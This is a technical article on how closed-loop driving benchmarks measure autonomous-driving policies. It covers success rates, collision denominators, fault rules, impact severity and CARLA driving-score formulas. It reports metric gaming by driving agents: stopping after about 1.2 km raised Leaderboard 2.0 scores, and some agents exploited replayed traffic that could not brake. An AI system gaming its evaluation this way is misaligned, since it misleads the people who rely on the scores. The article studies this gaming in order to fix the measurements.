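Even under a strict condition, a success may have little to do with the policy. The October 2026 study *Comfortably Stuck*, which examined the software that runs Bench2Drive tests, included a baseline car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the prescribed route. This car cannot brake for a pedestrian or go round an obstacle, yet it succeeded on 20% of a ten-route subset. UniAD and VAD, two well-known models that drive from camera images, succeeded on 30%.

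With ten routes, the gap between 20% and 30% is a single route, which is far too small a difference to rank the three. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the subset as a tool for fast iteration. The baseline still shows that a car can succeed on some of these routes without reacting to anything.

The study also found that the benchmark's controller was doing some of the steering. UniAD and VAD each output a planned path, which the controller turns into steering commands. It calculates one angle towards a point about 4 metres ahead on the model's path and another towards the next target point on the prescribed route. By default, it uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. This was meant to steady the car on straight roads and help it with sudden turns, but in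 some scenarios the controller used the route angle instead of the model's in more than half of all frames.

The researchers switched this correction off and reran the same ten routes. They then corrected a second problem, which was that the target points were much further away in the tests than in the training data. For UniAD, the median distance was 65 metres in the tests and 5 metres in the training data.

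| Success rate on ten routes | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Default software | 30% | 30% |
| Without the steering correction | 0% | 30% |
| Without the correction and with closer target points | 10% | 30% |

The two models look equal under the default software, but only UniAD depended on the correction. The correction can also worsen a model's driving, because it may replace the sharp turn needed to avoid an obstacle with a gentler one towards the route.

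Results on all 220 routes show a similar pattern. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) lists success rates of 19% for UniAD and 17% for VAD. With both fixes, *Comfortably Stuck* measured 11% for UniAD and 18% for VAD. UniAD's rate is again much lower with the fixes while VAD's barely changes, though other differences between the two sets of tests may contribute. *Comfortably Stuck* recommends that the controller never overrule a model's steering, and that papers with results from the default software report the corrected score next to them.

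## Collision rate

Papers calculate a collision rate in three ways:

collisions per run = collisions / runs

collisions per kilometre = collisions / kilometres driven

collisions per 1,000 steps = 1,000 × collisions / time steps

Many papers report collision rate as the percentage of runs with a collision. This equals the average number of collisions per run if a collision ends the run, but the two can differ widely if the run continues. For example, the robots that Xu and colleagues tested in a dynamic environment averaged 40.7 collisions per run.

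To score policies A and B per step, suppose that both drive at 10 metres per second, act every tenth of a second and have a time limit of six minutes. A successful run then takes 1,000 steps and a stalled run takes 3,600.

| | Policy A | Policy B | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | 8% | 2% | 4.0 |
| Per kilometre | 0.085 (one per 11.8 km) | 0.024 (one per 41.5 km) | 3.5 |
| Per 1,000 steps | 0.079 | 0.013 | 6.3 |

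Policy B does better on all three measures, but its lead is largest when collisions are counted per step. This is because it spends nearly half its steps standing still in stalled runs, which adds time but no distance.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third policy, C, drives the same route 100 times. It reaches the goal 6 times, collides 4 times at 500 metres, and stalls 90 times after 100 metres. It collides in 4% of runs, half the rate of policy A. But it drives only 17 kilometres in total, so it has one collision every 4.25 kilometres, compared with one every 11.8 kilometres for A. A per-run rate compares policies fairly only when they drive similar distances.

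*DriveVLM-RL* reports training results for TIRL-SAC, an agent whose reward only penalises collisions, and Chen-SAC, whose reward also covers speed, lane position and smooth steering.

| | TIRL-SAC | Chen-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per episode | 14 m | 561 m |
| Episodes with a collision | 8.3% | 29.3% |
| Collisions per kilometre | 130.8 | 2.7 |
| Collisions per 1,000 steps | 3.0 | 1.8 |

TIRL-SAC has a much lower collision rate per episode but a much higher one per kilometre. The published rates per kilometre are puzzlingly high, since dividing the share of episodes with a collision by the distance gives only 5.9 and 0.5 collisions per kilometre. Averaging the rates of individual episodes could explain this. For example, a run that crashes after 10 metres has a rate of 100 collisions per kilometre. Averaging it with a 990-metre run without a crash gives 50 per kilometre, although the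 two runs together had one collision in one kilometre. Dividing total collisions by total distance avoids this problem, though the ranking here is the same either way.

### Cars that hardly move

A parked car that nothing hits has a collision rate of zero per run and per step, but its rate per kilometre is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Some trained agents come close to staying parked. The table shows test results from *DriveVLM-RL* for five methods, each trained three times and tested on ten routes. The last column is collisions per run divided by the average distance.

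| Method | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per run (m) | Success rate | Collisions per run | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RM | 0.08 | 3.6 | 0% | 0.00 | 0 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0% | 0.03 | about 9 |
| VLM-RL | 14.4 | 138 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 14.5 | 187 | 57% | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| Chen-SAC | 24.3 | 162 | 50% | 0.50 | 3.1 |

VLM-RM and RoboCLIP had the fewest collisions per run, but neither ever reached a goal. Counting collisions per kilometre moves RoboCLIP from second place to last, although it collided only once. VLM-RM still ranks first because it had no collisions, but it drove only about 108 metres across all 30 runs. Readers therefore need to see the total distance driven alongside the collision rate.

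The choice of test scenes can also make a collision rate of zero easy to achieve. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, built their general driving test from recorded scenes and excluded those in which the recorded car stood still, which left 137 scenes. A policy could still park in these scenes, but that would show up in the route completion figure, which they report separately.

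### Runs that end before a collision can happen

If leaving the road ends a run, a policy can have a lower collision rate because it leaves the road more often. Suppose one policy always reaches a certain junction and crashes there in 10% of runs. A second policy is equally likely to crash there when it reaches the junction, but it leaves the road before the junction in half its runs. Its collision rate is therefore only 5%, and would double if it learned to stay on the road.

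A run that ends for another reason can no longer end in a collision. Statisticians call such endings competing risks, and they are common in driving tests. In Noguchi and Yamamoto's tests, a run can end when the car leaves the road or its route. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), a run ends when the car reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road. A time limit has a similar effect, because a shorter limit leaves less time to collide.

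A policy can have a low collision rate because its runs end in other ways, such as leaving the road, before it can collide. Reporting the share of runs that ended in each way mostly solves this problem. It also lets readers check the worst case by counting every run that ended off the road as a collision. If a policy still has the lower collision rate, those failures cannot explain its lead.

Papers also differ on whether leaving the road counts as a collision. Noguchi and Yamamoto extended their simulator to register impacts with barriers and road boundaries as collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues count only contact with other vehicles as a collision and record crossing the road edge separately. A car that slides into a kerb would raise the collision rate in the first study but not the second.

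### What the car hits, and how hard

A single collision rate may not show whom the car hits, and the ranking of methods can depend on which collisions are counted. In one experiment, *DriveVLM-RL* trained three methods without a collision penalty. Hitting a car still ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not. By the end of training, VLM-RL had a lower collision rate with cars than DriveVLM-RL (17% of episodes against 23%), but it hit pedestrians and riders in more of its recent episodes (34% against 27%).

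The force of the impact also matters. In tests, VLM-RL had 0.13 collisions per run at an average speed of 4.6 km/h, while DriveVLM-RL had 0.20 at an average of 0.7 km/h. The paper describes VLM-RL's collisions as "rare but violent", but "violent" is too strong a word for impacts at walking pace. The comparison is also based on only about four collisions for VLM-RL and six for DriveVLM-RL.

Average collision speed depends on whether the average covers only collisions or all time steps. During training, the method ASAP-PPO had an average collision speed of 0.04 kilometres per hour, but this average counted every time step without a collision as zero. It therefore does not by itself support the paper's conclusion that ASAP-PPO often touched objects at very low speed. In the tests, where the average covered only actual collisions, the figure was 7.1 kilometres per hour.

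Impact speed alone is a rough guide to injury, because hitting a lorry differs from hitting a bicycle. Cornelisse and colleagues instead calculate how much the impact changes the agent's own velocity, a quantity called Δv that crash researchers use to estimate the risk to a vehicle's occupants:

Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (1 + e) × closing speed

Here m₁ is the mass of the agent's vehicle and m₂ is the mass of whatever it hits. The closing speed is how fast the two approach each other along the line between their centres. The number e, which the researchers set to 0.1, describes how much they bounce apart. The simulator has no real masses, so they estimate a vehicle's mass from its length and width.

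If a 1,500-kilogram car drives at 10 metres per second into an identical parked car, its Δv is ½ × 1.1 × 10 = 5.5 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, its Δv is 0.55. If the same car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, its Δv is 0.52. By this measure, hitting the pedestrian is slightly less severe than hitting the parked car at 1 metre per second, even though the pedestrian's own velocity changes by about 10.5 metres per second. The agent's Δv therefore suits collisions between vehicles, and a study that includes pedestrians should also calculate the pedestrian's Δv.

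### Struck from behind by a recording

Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other vehicles cannot brake for the agent. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects collision counts. They turned recorded drives into 3D scenes and tested four existing driving models in them, first with replayed traffic and then with the same vehicles on the same routes but braking when something blocked them. A collision counted as the model's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle had hit it from behind.

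The table shows the number of episodes with each kind of collision, out of 656 in each kind of traffic.

| Model | Replayed: at fault | Replayed: not at fault | Reacting: at fault | Reacting: not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 50 | 32 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 52 | 29 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 58 | 32 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 35 | 46 | 0 |
| All four | 113 | 195 | 139 | 9 |

In replayed traffic, most collisions were not the model's fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. Nearly all of them disappeared once the other vehicles could brake. Only 6% followed hard braking, so sudden stops were not the main cause.

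Total collisions, which include those where the model was not at fault, give a misleading ranking of these models. VAD has the fewest in replayed traffic and the most in reacting traffic. Ranking the models by at-fault collisions in replayed traffic reverses the order. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but VAD's apparent advantage in replayed traffic clearly came from being hit less often by vehicles that could not stop.

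Li and colleagues also state that replayed traffic hides collisions that the model itself causes. The evidence for this is weaker because the rise from 113 to 139 is not statistically significant. If the rise is real, competing risks could explain it, since a run that ends when a replayed car rear-ends the agent cannot continue to a collision that the agent causes.

Reactive traffic isn't necessarily realistic, and Li and colleagues did not test whether theirs matches real driving. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), the same recorded human drives scored 75.9 out of 100 among vehicles following a simple car-following rule, but 94.3 among vehicles controlled by a learned model. The rule-based vehicles could go first at a junction without taking the agent's car into account. In Jaeger and colleagues' results, the collision score of recorded human drives fell from 98.8 in replayed traffic to 85.6 in rule-based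 traffic. A recorded human cannot respond when the other cars depart from the recording, so such low scores are partly artefacts, like the rear-end collisions in replayed traffic.

### Rules for deciding fault

Counting only at-fault collisions removes many of these artefacts. Distelzweig and colleagues describe a rule based on the one in nuPlan, which works through these steps:

1. If the agent's car is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second, the collision is not its fault.
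2. If the other vehicle is stationary, the agent is at fault for driving into it.
3. If the other vehicle is within a 60-degree cone ahead and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 metres per second, the agent is at fault.
4. If the contact comes from the side or from behind, the agent is at fault only if it was changing lanes. The software detects a lane change when the car overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted more than 0.3 metres sideways.
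5. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist is the agent's fault.

Cornelisse and colleagues use a simpler rule, taken from part of the NAVSIM benchmark. The agent is at fault if the other vehicle is in front of it at impact and the agent is moving towards that vehicle. Together with the rule in *AETHER*, this makes three definitions, and who is at fault in some ordinary crashes depends on which one is used.

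| Crash | Distelzweig and colleagues | Cornelisse and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster car hits the agent from behind in its lane | Not at fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| The agent changes lanes into a car beside it | At fault | Not at fault | At fault |
| Another car drives into the side of the moving agent, which is keeping its lane | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault |
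| A pedestrian walks into the stopped agent | At fault | Not at fault | Not at fault |

The simpler rule fails in the second row, where the agent plainly caused the crash. The last row matters in the simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues use, because its pedestrians replay recordings. A recorded pedestrian can walk into a stopped car, and if the fifth step applies without exception, the car is at fault. At-fault rates from different papers are therefore no more comparable than success rates defined by different conditions.

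Under all three rules, an agent that stops for no reason on a fast road and is then hit from behind is also not at fault. Reporting the total collision rate next to the at-fault rate makes such behaviour easier to notice.

### Fault and severity in a self-play study

Cornelisse and colleagues report both fault and severity in their June 2026 comparison of self-play policies with and without human driving data. They tested each policy in 10,000 recorded 9-second scenes with replayed traffic. The last column is the difference between the two published rates.

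| Human driving data | All collisions | At fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Ten minutes of human data raised the policy's overall collision rate because other vehicles ran into it four times as often. Its at-fault collision rate fell by a third.

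Speed probably explains much of this. Policies with human data averaged 64 steps per episode, compared with 38 for pure self-play. The replayed cars behind are unlikely to hit a car that gets well ahead of the recorded driver's position, but they have more time to hit a slower one. The comparison also depends on the denominator. If the 10-minute policy also averaged 64 steps, it had about 0.6 collisions per 1,000 steps, slightly fewer than the 0.7 for pure self-play.

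A run that ends off the road cannot later end in a collision, and the policies trained with human data left the road more often. This competing risk could have lowered their collision rates, but the worst-case check rules it out as the main explanation. With 30 minutes of human data, the policy left the road in 1.4% of runs, 0.8 points more than pure self-play. If all of those extra runs had instead ended in at-fault collisions, the policy's at-fault collision rate would have risen only to 1.5%, still below the 2.1% for pure self-play.

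At-fault collisions were also less severe with human data. The share with a Δv above 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second), where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The highest Δv fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

These percentages don't quite fit the listed collision totals of 213 and 62, but they do fit totals of 172 and 51. With either pair of totals, pure self-play caused 40 to 50 severe collisions, and the policy with human data caused about one. If the percentages are right, the mean Δv for pure self-play was above 2.5 metres per second, not 2.10 as published. The published fall in the mean, from 2.10 to 1.78, therefore probably understates the improvement.

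The policy in this comparison has an at-fault collision rate of 0.6%, the same as the policy with 3 hours of data. If they are the same policy, human data reduced all collisions by a factor of 1.7, at-fault collisions by 3.5 and severe at-fault collisions by roughly 40. The last factor is very imprecise because it depends on a single collision, but the overall collision rate clearly understates the effect of human data.

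A collision counted as at-fault may still have been unavoidable. On the 200 most interactive scenes, the at-fault rates of the best policies with human data rose to 2.1–2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that no driver could have avoided them. The rule counts such a crash as the agent's fault because the other car is in front.

An agent can also learn to avoid replayed traffic specifically. The researchers trained some agents directly against replayed traffic, and their at-fault collision rates there were only 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than that of any policy in the table. When these agents drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. A low collision rate in the kind of traffic an agent trained with is therefore weak evidence that its rate will be low in other traffic.

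### RAD's threefold reduction

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also relied on replayed traffic in *RAD*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that drives from camera images, and reported a collision rate three times lower than that of models trained only by imitation.

The model was first trained to imitate human drivers, using 2,000 hours of recorded driving. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, alternating with further imitation, in photorealistic three-dimensional scenes rebuilt from short clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. Of the 4,305 scenes, 3,968 were used for training and 337 for testing. In every scene, the other road users replay their recorded movements.

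The collision rate is the number of clips with a collision divided by the total number of clips. The reward consists only of penalties, which the model receives for hitting a moving or stationary object, straying more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or pointing more than 40 degrees away from the human's direction. Any of these ends a training run, and probably a test run too.

| Model | Clips with a collision | Clips with a deviation | Average distance from the human path (m) | Forward jerk |
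|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 33.5% | 31.4% | 0.304 | 5.3 |
| GenAD | 34.1% | 29.1% | 0.265 | 11.4 |
| VADv2 | 27.0% | 24.3% | 0.273 | 7.8 |
| RAD | 8.9% | 6.3% | 0.257 | 4.5 |

Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes, so lower values mean a smoother ride. RAD leads on every metric shown. It collided in 30 of the 337 clips, while VADv2, the best of its rivals, collided in 91.

The other methods left the human path much more often than RAD, which would have stopped some of their runs before a collision. This does not explain RAD's lower collision rate, because the gap widens when runs with a deviation are left out. The collision rate is then 9.5% for RAD and 35.7% for VADv2, a ratio of 3.8 instead of 3.0.

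Deviations can affect closer comparisons, however. Gao and colleagues also tested weaker versions of RAD, each with part of the training method removed. One collided in 17.8% of clips and deviated in 15.1%, while another collided in 18.7% and deviated in 7.7%. The first looks slightly safer, but excluding the runs that ended in a deviation raises the collision rates to 21.0% and 20.3%, which reverses the order.

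Reinforcement learning accounts for most, but not all, of RAD's improvement over VADv2. A version of RAD trained only by imitation collided in 22.9% of clips, already a lower rate than VADv2's. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 8.9%, a factor of 2.6. Removing only the penalty for hitting moving objects raised it to 23.8%, which suggests that learning from collisions was essential.

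The 8.9% figure may somewhat understate the collision rate. Gao and colleagues tried five mixtures of reinforcement learning and imitation and kept the one with the fewest collisions, apparently on the same 337 clips they used for the final comparison, so its result may be partly luck. The second-best mixture collided in 12.5% of clips, still less than half of VADv2's rate, so the conclusion that the training helped still holds, though the factor of three is less certain.

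Replayed traffic is a bigger concern. When RAD is hit from behind in simulation, an additional training signal encourages it to accelerate. This is useful when the car behind is a recording, but on a road the following driver would normally brake. RAD was trained in thousands of scenes where the other cars couldn't brake for it, while the other three models were trained only on human recordings. Part of RAD's lead may therefore come from getting out of the way of replayed cars. The paper doesn't separate collisions by fault. Testing all four models with traffic that reacts, and counting at-fault collisions separately, would show how large that part is.

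None of the paper's nine metrics measures progress either. They cover collisions, departures from the human path and smoothness. A car parked on the path would score almost perfectly unless something hit it, because it is perfectly smooth and the researchers measure departures from the nearest point on the path. RAD probably does not drive this way, since it also learned to imitate humans and a stopped car in dense replayed traffic would often be struck. But it could still drive more slowly than the methods it was compared with. The average speed and the distance driven per clip would show whether it does.

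In RAD's tests on selected dense scenes with replayed traffic, adding reinforcement learning to imitation reduced the share of clips with a collision by more than half, to 8.9%. This result is too narrow to support the claim that RAD is "three times safer". The paper gives no collision rate per kilometre and no measure of severity. The researchers also chose the clips for their danger, so 8.9% does not estimate how often RAD would crash in ordinary traffic.

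## Driving scores that combine progress and infractions

Researchers who want a single ranking often combine progress and infractions into one number, because a car that barely moves can have an excellent collision rate and one that reaches every goal may hit other road users on the way. To score well, a policy must both make progress and avoid infractions. The best-known example is CARLA's driving score.

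### The CARLA formula

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives this formula for each route:

driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes. P starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1.

| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
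| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Taking more than four minutes over a scenario | 0.70 |
| Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic | down to 0.70, applied after each quarter of the route |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

Distance driven off the road does not count as progress. A collision does not end the route, so the car can continue to make progress and incur penalties. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6.

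The overall score is the average of the route scores, which differs from average completion multiplied by the average penalty factor. Suppose a car finishes one route with a penalty factor of 0.5 and completes half of another without an infraction. It scores 50 on each route, so its overall score is 50, but multiplying the averages (75 and 0.75) gives about 56.

If all of policy A's and policy B's collisions are with vehicles and end the run, a crash at 500 metres scores 50 × 0.60 = 30, the same as a stall at 300 metres. Policy A then averages 93.0 and policy B 82.5. Even a collision factor of zero would leave A ahead, by 90.6 to 81.9, because a crash can lose at most the points for its own route, whereas a reward function can set the collision penalty as high as needed.

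### Why it paid to stop after 1.2 kilometres

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found that a car could raise its driving score by giving up early. Suppose that a car commits infractions at a constant rate, so that each kilometre multiplies P by a factor I. After a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, the expected score is approximately:

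score(x) = 100 × x × I^(xL)

Progress grows in proportion to distance, but P shrinks exponentially. The score peaks where its derivative is zero:

100 × I^(xL) × (1 + xL ln I) = 0, so x = −1 / (L ln I)

For their own model, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 and L = 10.295 km. This gives x = 0.115, so the car would maximize its score by stopping after about 1.2 km. The best stopping distance, xL = −1 / ln I, does not depend on the route length. On a 10.295 km route, finishing gives the highest score only if I is at least 0.907, which corresponds to about one vehicle collision every 5 km.

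Stopping lowers the score only by leaving part of the route unfinished. CARLA ends a route when the car has taken no action for 180 seconds, but it applies no penalty factor for this.

The researchers tested the idea on 20 long routes with TransFuser++, a model trained to drive by imitation. Because I and L were only estimates, they set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

| TransFuser++ | Route completion | Average penalty factor | Driving score |
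|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by five without improving the driving. On the official test routes, the highest score Zimmerlin and colleagues list is 6.9, from a model that completed 18.1% of the distance. They infer that all good entries stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Low completion alone doesn't prove this, since cars also get stuck, but the CARLA team later confirmed that participants had learned to end the simulation partway.

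The same formula explains why scores on short and long routes differ so much. With I = 0.43, it predicts a score of 88 on a 150-metre route. TransFuser++ scored 84 on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about that long. Both benchmarks contain roughly one traffic scenario every 120 to 150 metres, so driving of much the same quality can score 84 on Bench2Drive and 0.96 on the other benchmark.

### Two repairs

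Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score, which replaces the accumulated penalty with the penalty per kilometre:

normalised score = 100 × x × I

Driving further at the same standard leaves I unchanged, so the score rises steadily until the goal.

CARLA chose a different repair in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps the product R × P but changes the penalty:

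P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of infractions of each type and c is a coefficient: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The first infraction lowers P about as much as before. Later ones have less effect, so ten vehicle collisions now give P = 0.125 instead of 0.006. CARLA calls the new penalty "linear", although only its denominator is linear in the number of infractions.

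We can test both repairs on two hypothetical cars. The steady car drives a 10.295 km route and hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre throughout, which corresponds to I = 0.43. The other car drives the first half of a 10 km route perfectly, then hits one vehicle in each remaining kilometre. The table also includes a harsher version of the normalised score, which Zimmerlin and colleagues used in their tests to prevent a general rise in scores. It multiplies every factor by 0.2, so a vehicle collision has a factor of 0.12.

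| Formula | Steady car stops at 1.18 km | Steady car finishes | Other car stops halfway | Other car finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.02 | 50 | 8 |
| Normalised, original factors | 4.9 | 43 | 50 | 77 |
| Normalised, harsher factors | 0.3 | 3.0 | 50 | 35 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 50 | 22 |

When infractions occur at a constant rate, both repairs remove the incentive to stop. But a car that can tell the road ahead is unusually hard may still gain by stopping. Under Leaderboard 2.1, the steady car also has little reason to finish, because it has 7.2 points halfway and the second half of the route adds only about half a point.

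The published results agree with the calculation for the steady car. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports a normalised score of 4.94 for TransFuser++ when it keeps driving. When TransFuser++ stops early, multiplying its published completion by its penalty per kilometre gives only about 2.

Gerstenecker and colleagues sensibly use the normalised score only on long routes. If researchers calculated the penalty separately for each short route, one vehicle collision in 150 metres would count as 6.7 collisions per kilometre and reduce that route's score by 97%.

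Leaderboard 2.1 still counts total infractions, so a car can lose points by driving further. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* compares two versions of TransFuser++ with an added collision detector. The version trained from scratch completed more of the distance than the fine-tuned one (46.4% against 41.9%) and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre (1.58 against 1.61), but its driving score was lower (4.88 against 5.07). The study attributes the lower score to infractions other than collisions. That is probably only part of the reason, because the published averages suggest that driving 7% further caused roughly half of the extra penalty.

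### One name for several scores

The driving score depends on the protocol, even on the same routes. Bench2Drive can be scored under two protocols, the CARLA v2 protocol and the Bench2Drive protocol. The CARLA v2 protocol is stricter and penalises slow driving in the score. *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) gives results under both for its own model and several earlier ones, and reports speed separately as "efficiency".

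| Model | Score, CARLA v2 protocol | Score, Bench2Drive protocol | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 198 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 158 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 129 |
| TCP-Traj | 36.78 | 59.90 | 77 |

Hydra-NeXt gains 8 points from the change of protocol alone. The other three models rank in the opposite order, and TCP-Traj, by far the slowest, gains 23 points. A paper could therefore report an improvement that does not exist if it compares its own model's score under the lenient protocol with a rival's under the strict one.

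Confusing the protocols can also lead to a wrong explanation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* attributes the modest driving score of SafeDrive, a cautious model, partly to penalties for driving too slowly. But the study's scores come from the Bench2Drive protocol, which omits those penalties. Timeouts could still have lowered the score.

CARLA Leaderboards 2.0 and 2.1 use different formulas for the driving score. CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two, but papers use the same name for both. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous scenarios, computes its driving score with the 2.1 formula.

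*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) uses the name "driving score" for a score that penalises only collisions, with a factor of 0.6 each, and counts progress only up to the first collision. In its left-turn test, the best agent had a driving score of 57 and an average penalty factor of 0.77. If a run can contain only one collision, an average of 0.77 means that more than half of the runs ended in one, which readers could not work out from the driving score alone.

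### What a fixed weighting hides

Any formula that merges progress and collisions also decides how much of one is worth how much of the other. Noguchi and Yamamoto introduced a score that multiplies route completion in ordinary traffic by the share of dangerous scenarios without a collision:

safety-weighted completion = route completion (ordinary) × (1 − collision rate (dangerous))

The score multiplies the completion rate on ordinary routes by the share of dangerous scenarios without a collision, and is meant to capture the trade-off between progress and safety. One policy had the lowest collision rate in the dangerous scenarios, 17.9%, but completed only 16% of the ordinary routes, so it received a low score of 13.1.

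The formula is less convincing for two other policies, which the researchers trained on different mixtures of recorded driving. The first mixture came from two noisy versions of the VAD model, and the second from one noisy version and a policy that acts at random.

| Training data | Completion, ordinary | Collision rate, ordinary | Collision rate, dangerous | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
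| Two noisy versions of VAD | 52.8% | 51.1% | 29.9% | 37.0 |
| Noisy VAD and random driving | 72.0% | 35.8% | 74.7% | 18.2 |

The first policy has twice the combined score, although the second gets further and collides less in ordinary traffic. The score ignores ordinary collisions altogether. If a share h of all drives were dangerous, the two policies would collide equally often when:

51.1 × (1 − h) + 29.9 × h = 35.8 × (1 − h) + 74.7 × h

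This gives h = 0.25, so the second policy would have fewer collisions overall unless more than a quarter of drives contained a sudden hazard, such as a vehicle cutting across the car's path. Such hazards are much rarer in real traffic. The first policy could still be preferable if the collisions it avoids are the most severe, but the combined score does not measure severity.

Noguchi and Yamamoto report a second score, the probability of avoiding a collision in both kinds of scenario. The first policy also scores higher on this measure, 34.3 to 16.3, because rare dangerous scenarios have the same weight as ordinary driving.

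CARLA's driving score can likewise give almost the same value to very different driving. Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, tested eight planners with the 2.1 software. Two pairs ended up with similar scores:

| Planner | Route completion | Average penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 84.7% | 0.87 | 74.4 |
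| PlanT 2.0 | 97.1% | 0.77 | 75.1 |
| TCP | 48.4% | 0.44 | 21.9 |
| MTR+MPC | 89.8% | 0.20 | 20.4 |

CaRL, the reinforcement learning agent whose designers matched its reward to the driving score, completed less of each route than PlanT 2.0, an imitation learning agent, but had a smaller penalty for infractions. TCP covered about half the route distance, while MTR+MPC covered most of it with far heavier penalties. The two agents in each pair have nearly equal driving scores, but an operator whose cars can call for help when they get stuck might prefer CaRL to PlanT 2.0 and TCP to MTR+MPC.

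A higher score also does not guarantee fewer of the worst accidents. On 36 routes of about 1.5 km, Gerstenecker and colleagues report a driving score of 74.7 for PlanT 2.0 and 73 for PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver it learned from. Yet PDM-Lite completed every route and had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.00, while PlanT 2.0 had a rate of 0.03. Reporting route completion and each type of infraction alongside the score would make such differences visible.

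### When the driving score and the success rate disagree

Bench2Drive counts a route as a success only if its driving score is 100. The success rate therefore measures how often a car drives perfectly, while the overall driving score also depends on how badly it does on the other routes.

In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared models on 228 simulated routes through roadworks. Their model, BF++, predicts the edges of the work zone and a path through it. SimLingo is an earlier driving model that combines camera images with language and had no special training for roadworks. The last row of the table is derived from the published scores and success counts.

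| | BF++ with camera and laser scanner | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Success rate | 33.3% (76 routes) | 38.2% (87 routes) |
| Route completion | 87.1% | 74.1% |
| Collisions | 47 | 71 |
| Average driving score on failed routes | 47 | 36 |

BF++ has a higher driving score than SimLingo but a lower success rate. SimLingo drove perfectly more often, but its failures were worse. The two metrics differ most on an earlier subset of 85 routes with lane changes and merges, where SimLingo succeeded 34 times and BF++ 17 times, yet their driving scores were similar, at 60.5 and 59.2 respectively.

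For a vehicle near road workers, the collision counts are a better reason to prefer BF++ than its lead in driving score, which could be due to chance. When Sahu and colleagues resampled the road layouts, the plausible range for the difference in driving score ran from about 3 points in SimLingo's favour to 13 in BF++'s. The collision counts may not reflect better planning, however, because BF++ has a separate laser scanner that slows the car for obstacles, while SimLingo uses its own speed control.

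## How many test runs and training runs a comparison needs

Like BF++'s lead over SimLingo, many published differences between driving agents could be due to chance. Another set of test runs would have given a different score, and training with another random seed would have produced a different policy.

Suppose that researchers train k policies with different seeds and test each one in n runs. Let p be the average success rate and σ the standard deviation of the policies' true success rates. The variance of the reported average is then approximately:

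variance = σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)

Testing the same policies more times shrinks only the term that contains n. The table shows the standard error (the square root of the variance) for p = 80% and σ = 5 percentage points.

| Policies trained | Test runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 20 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.9 points |

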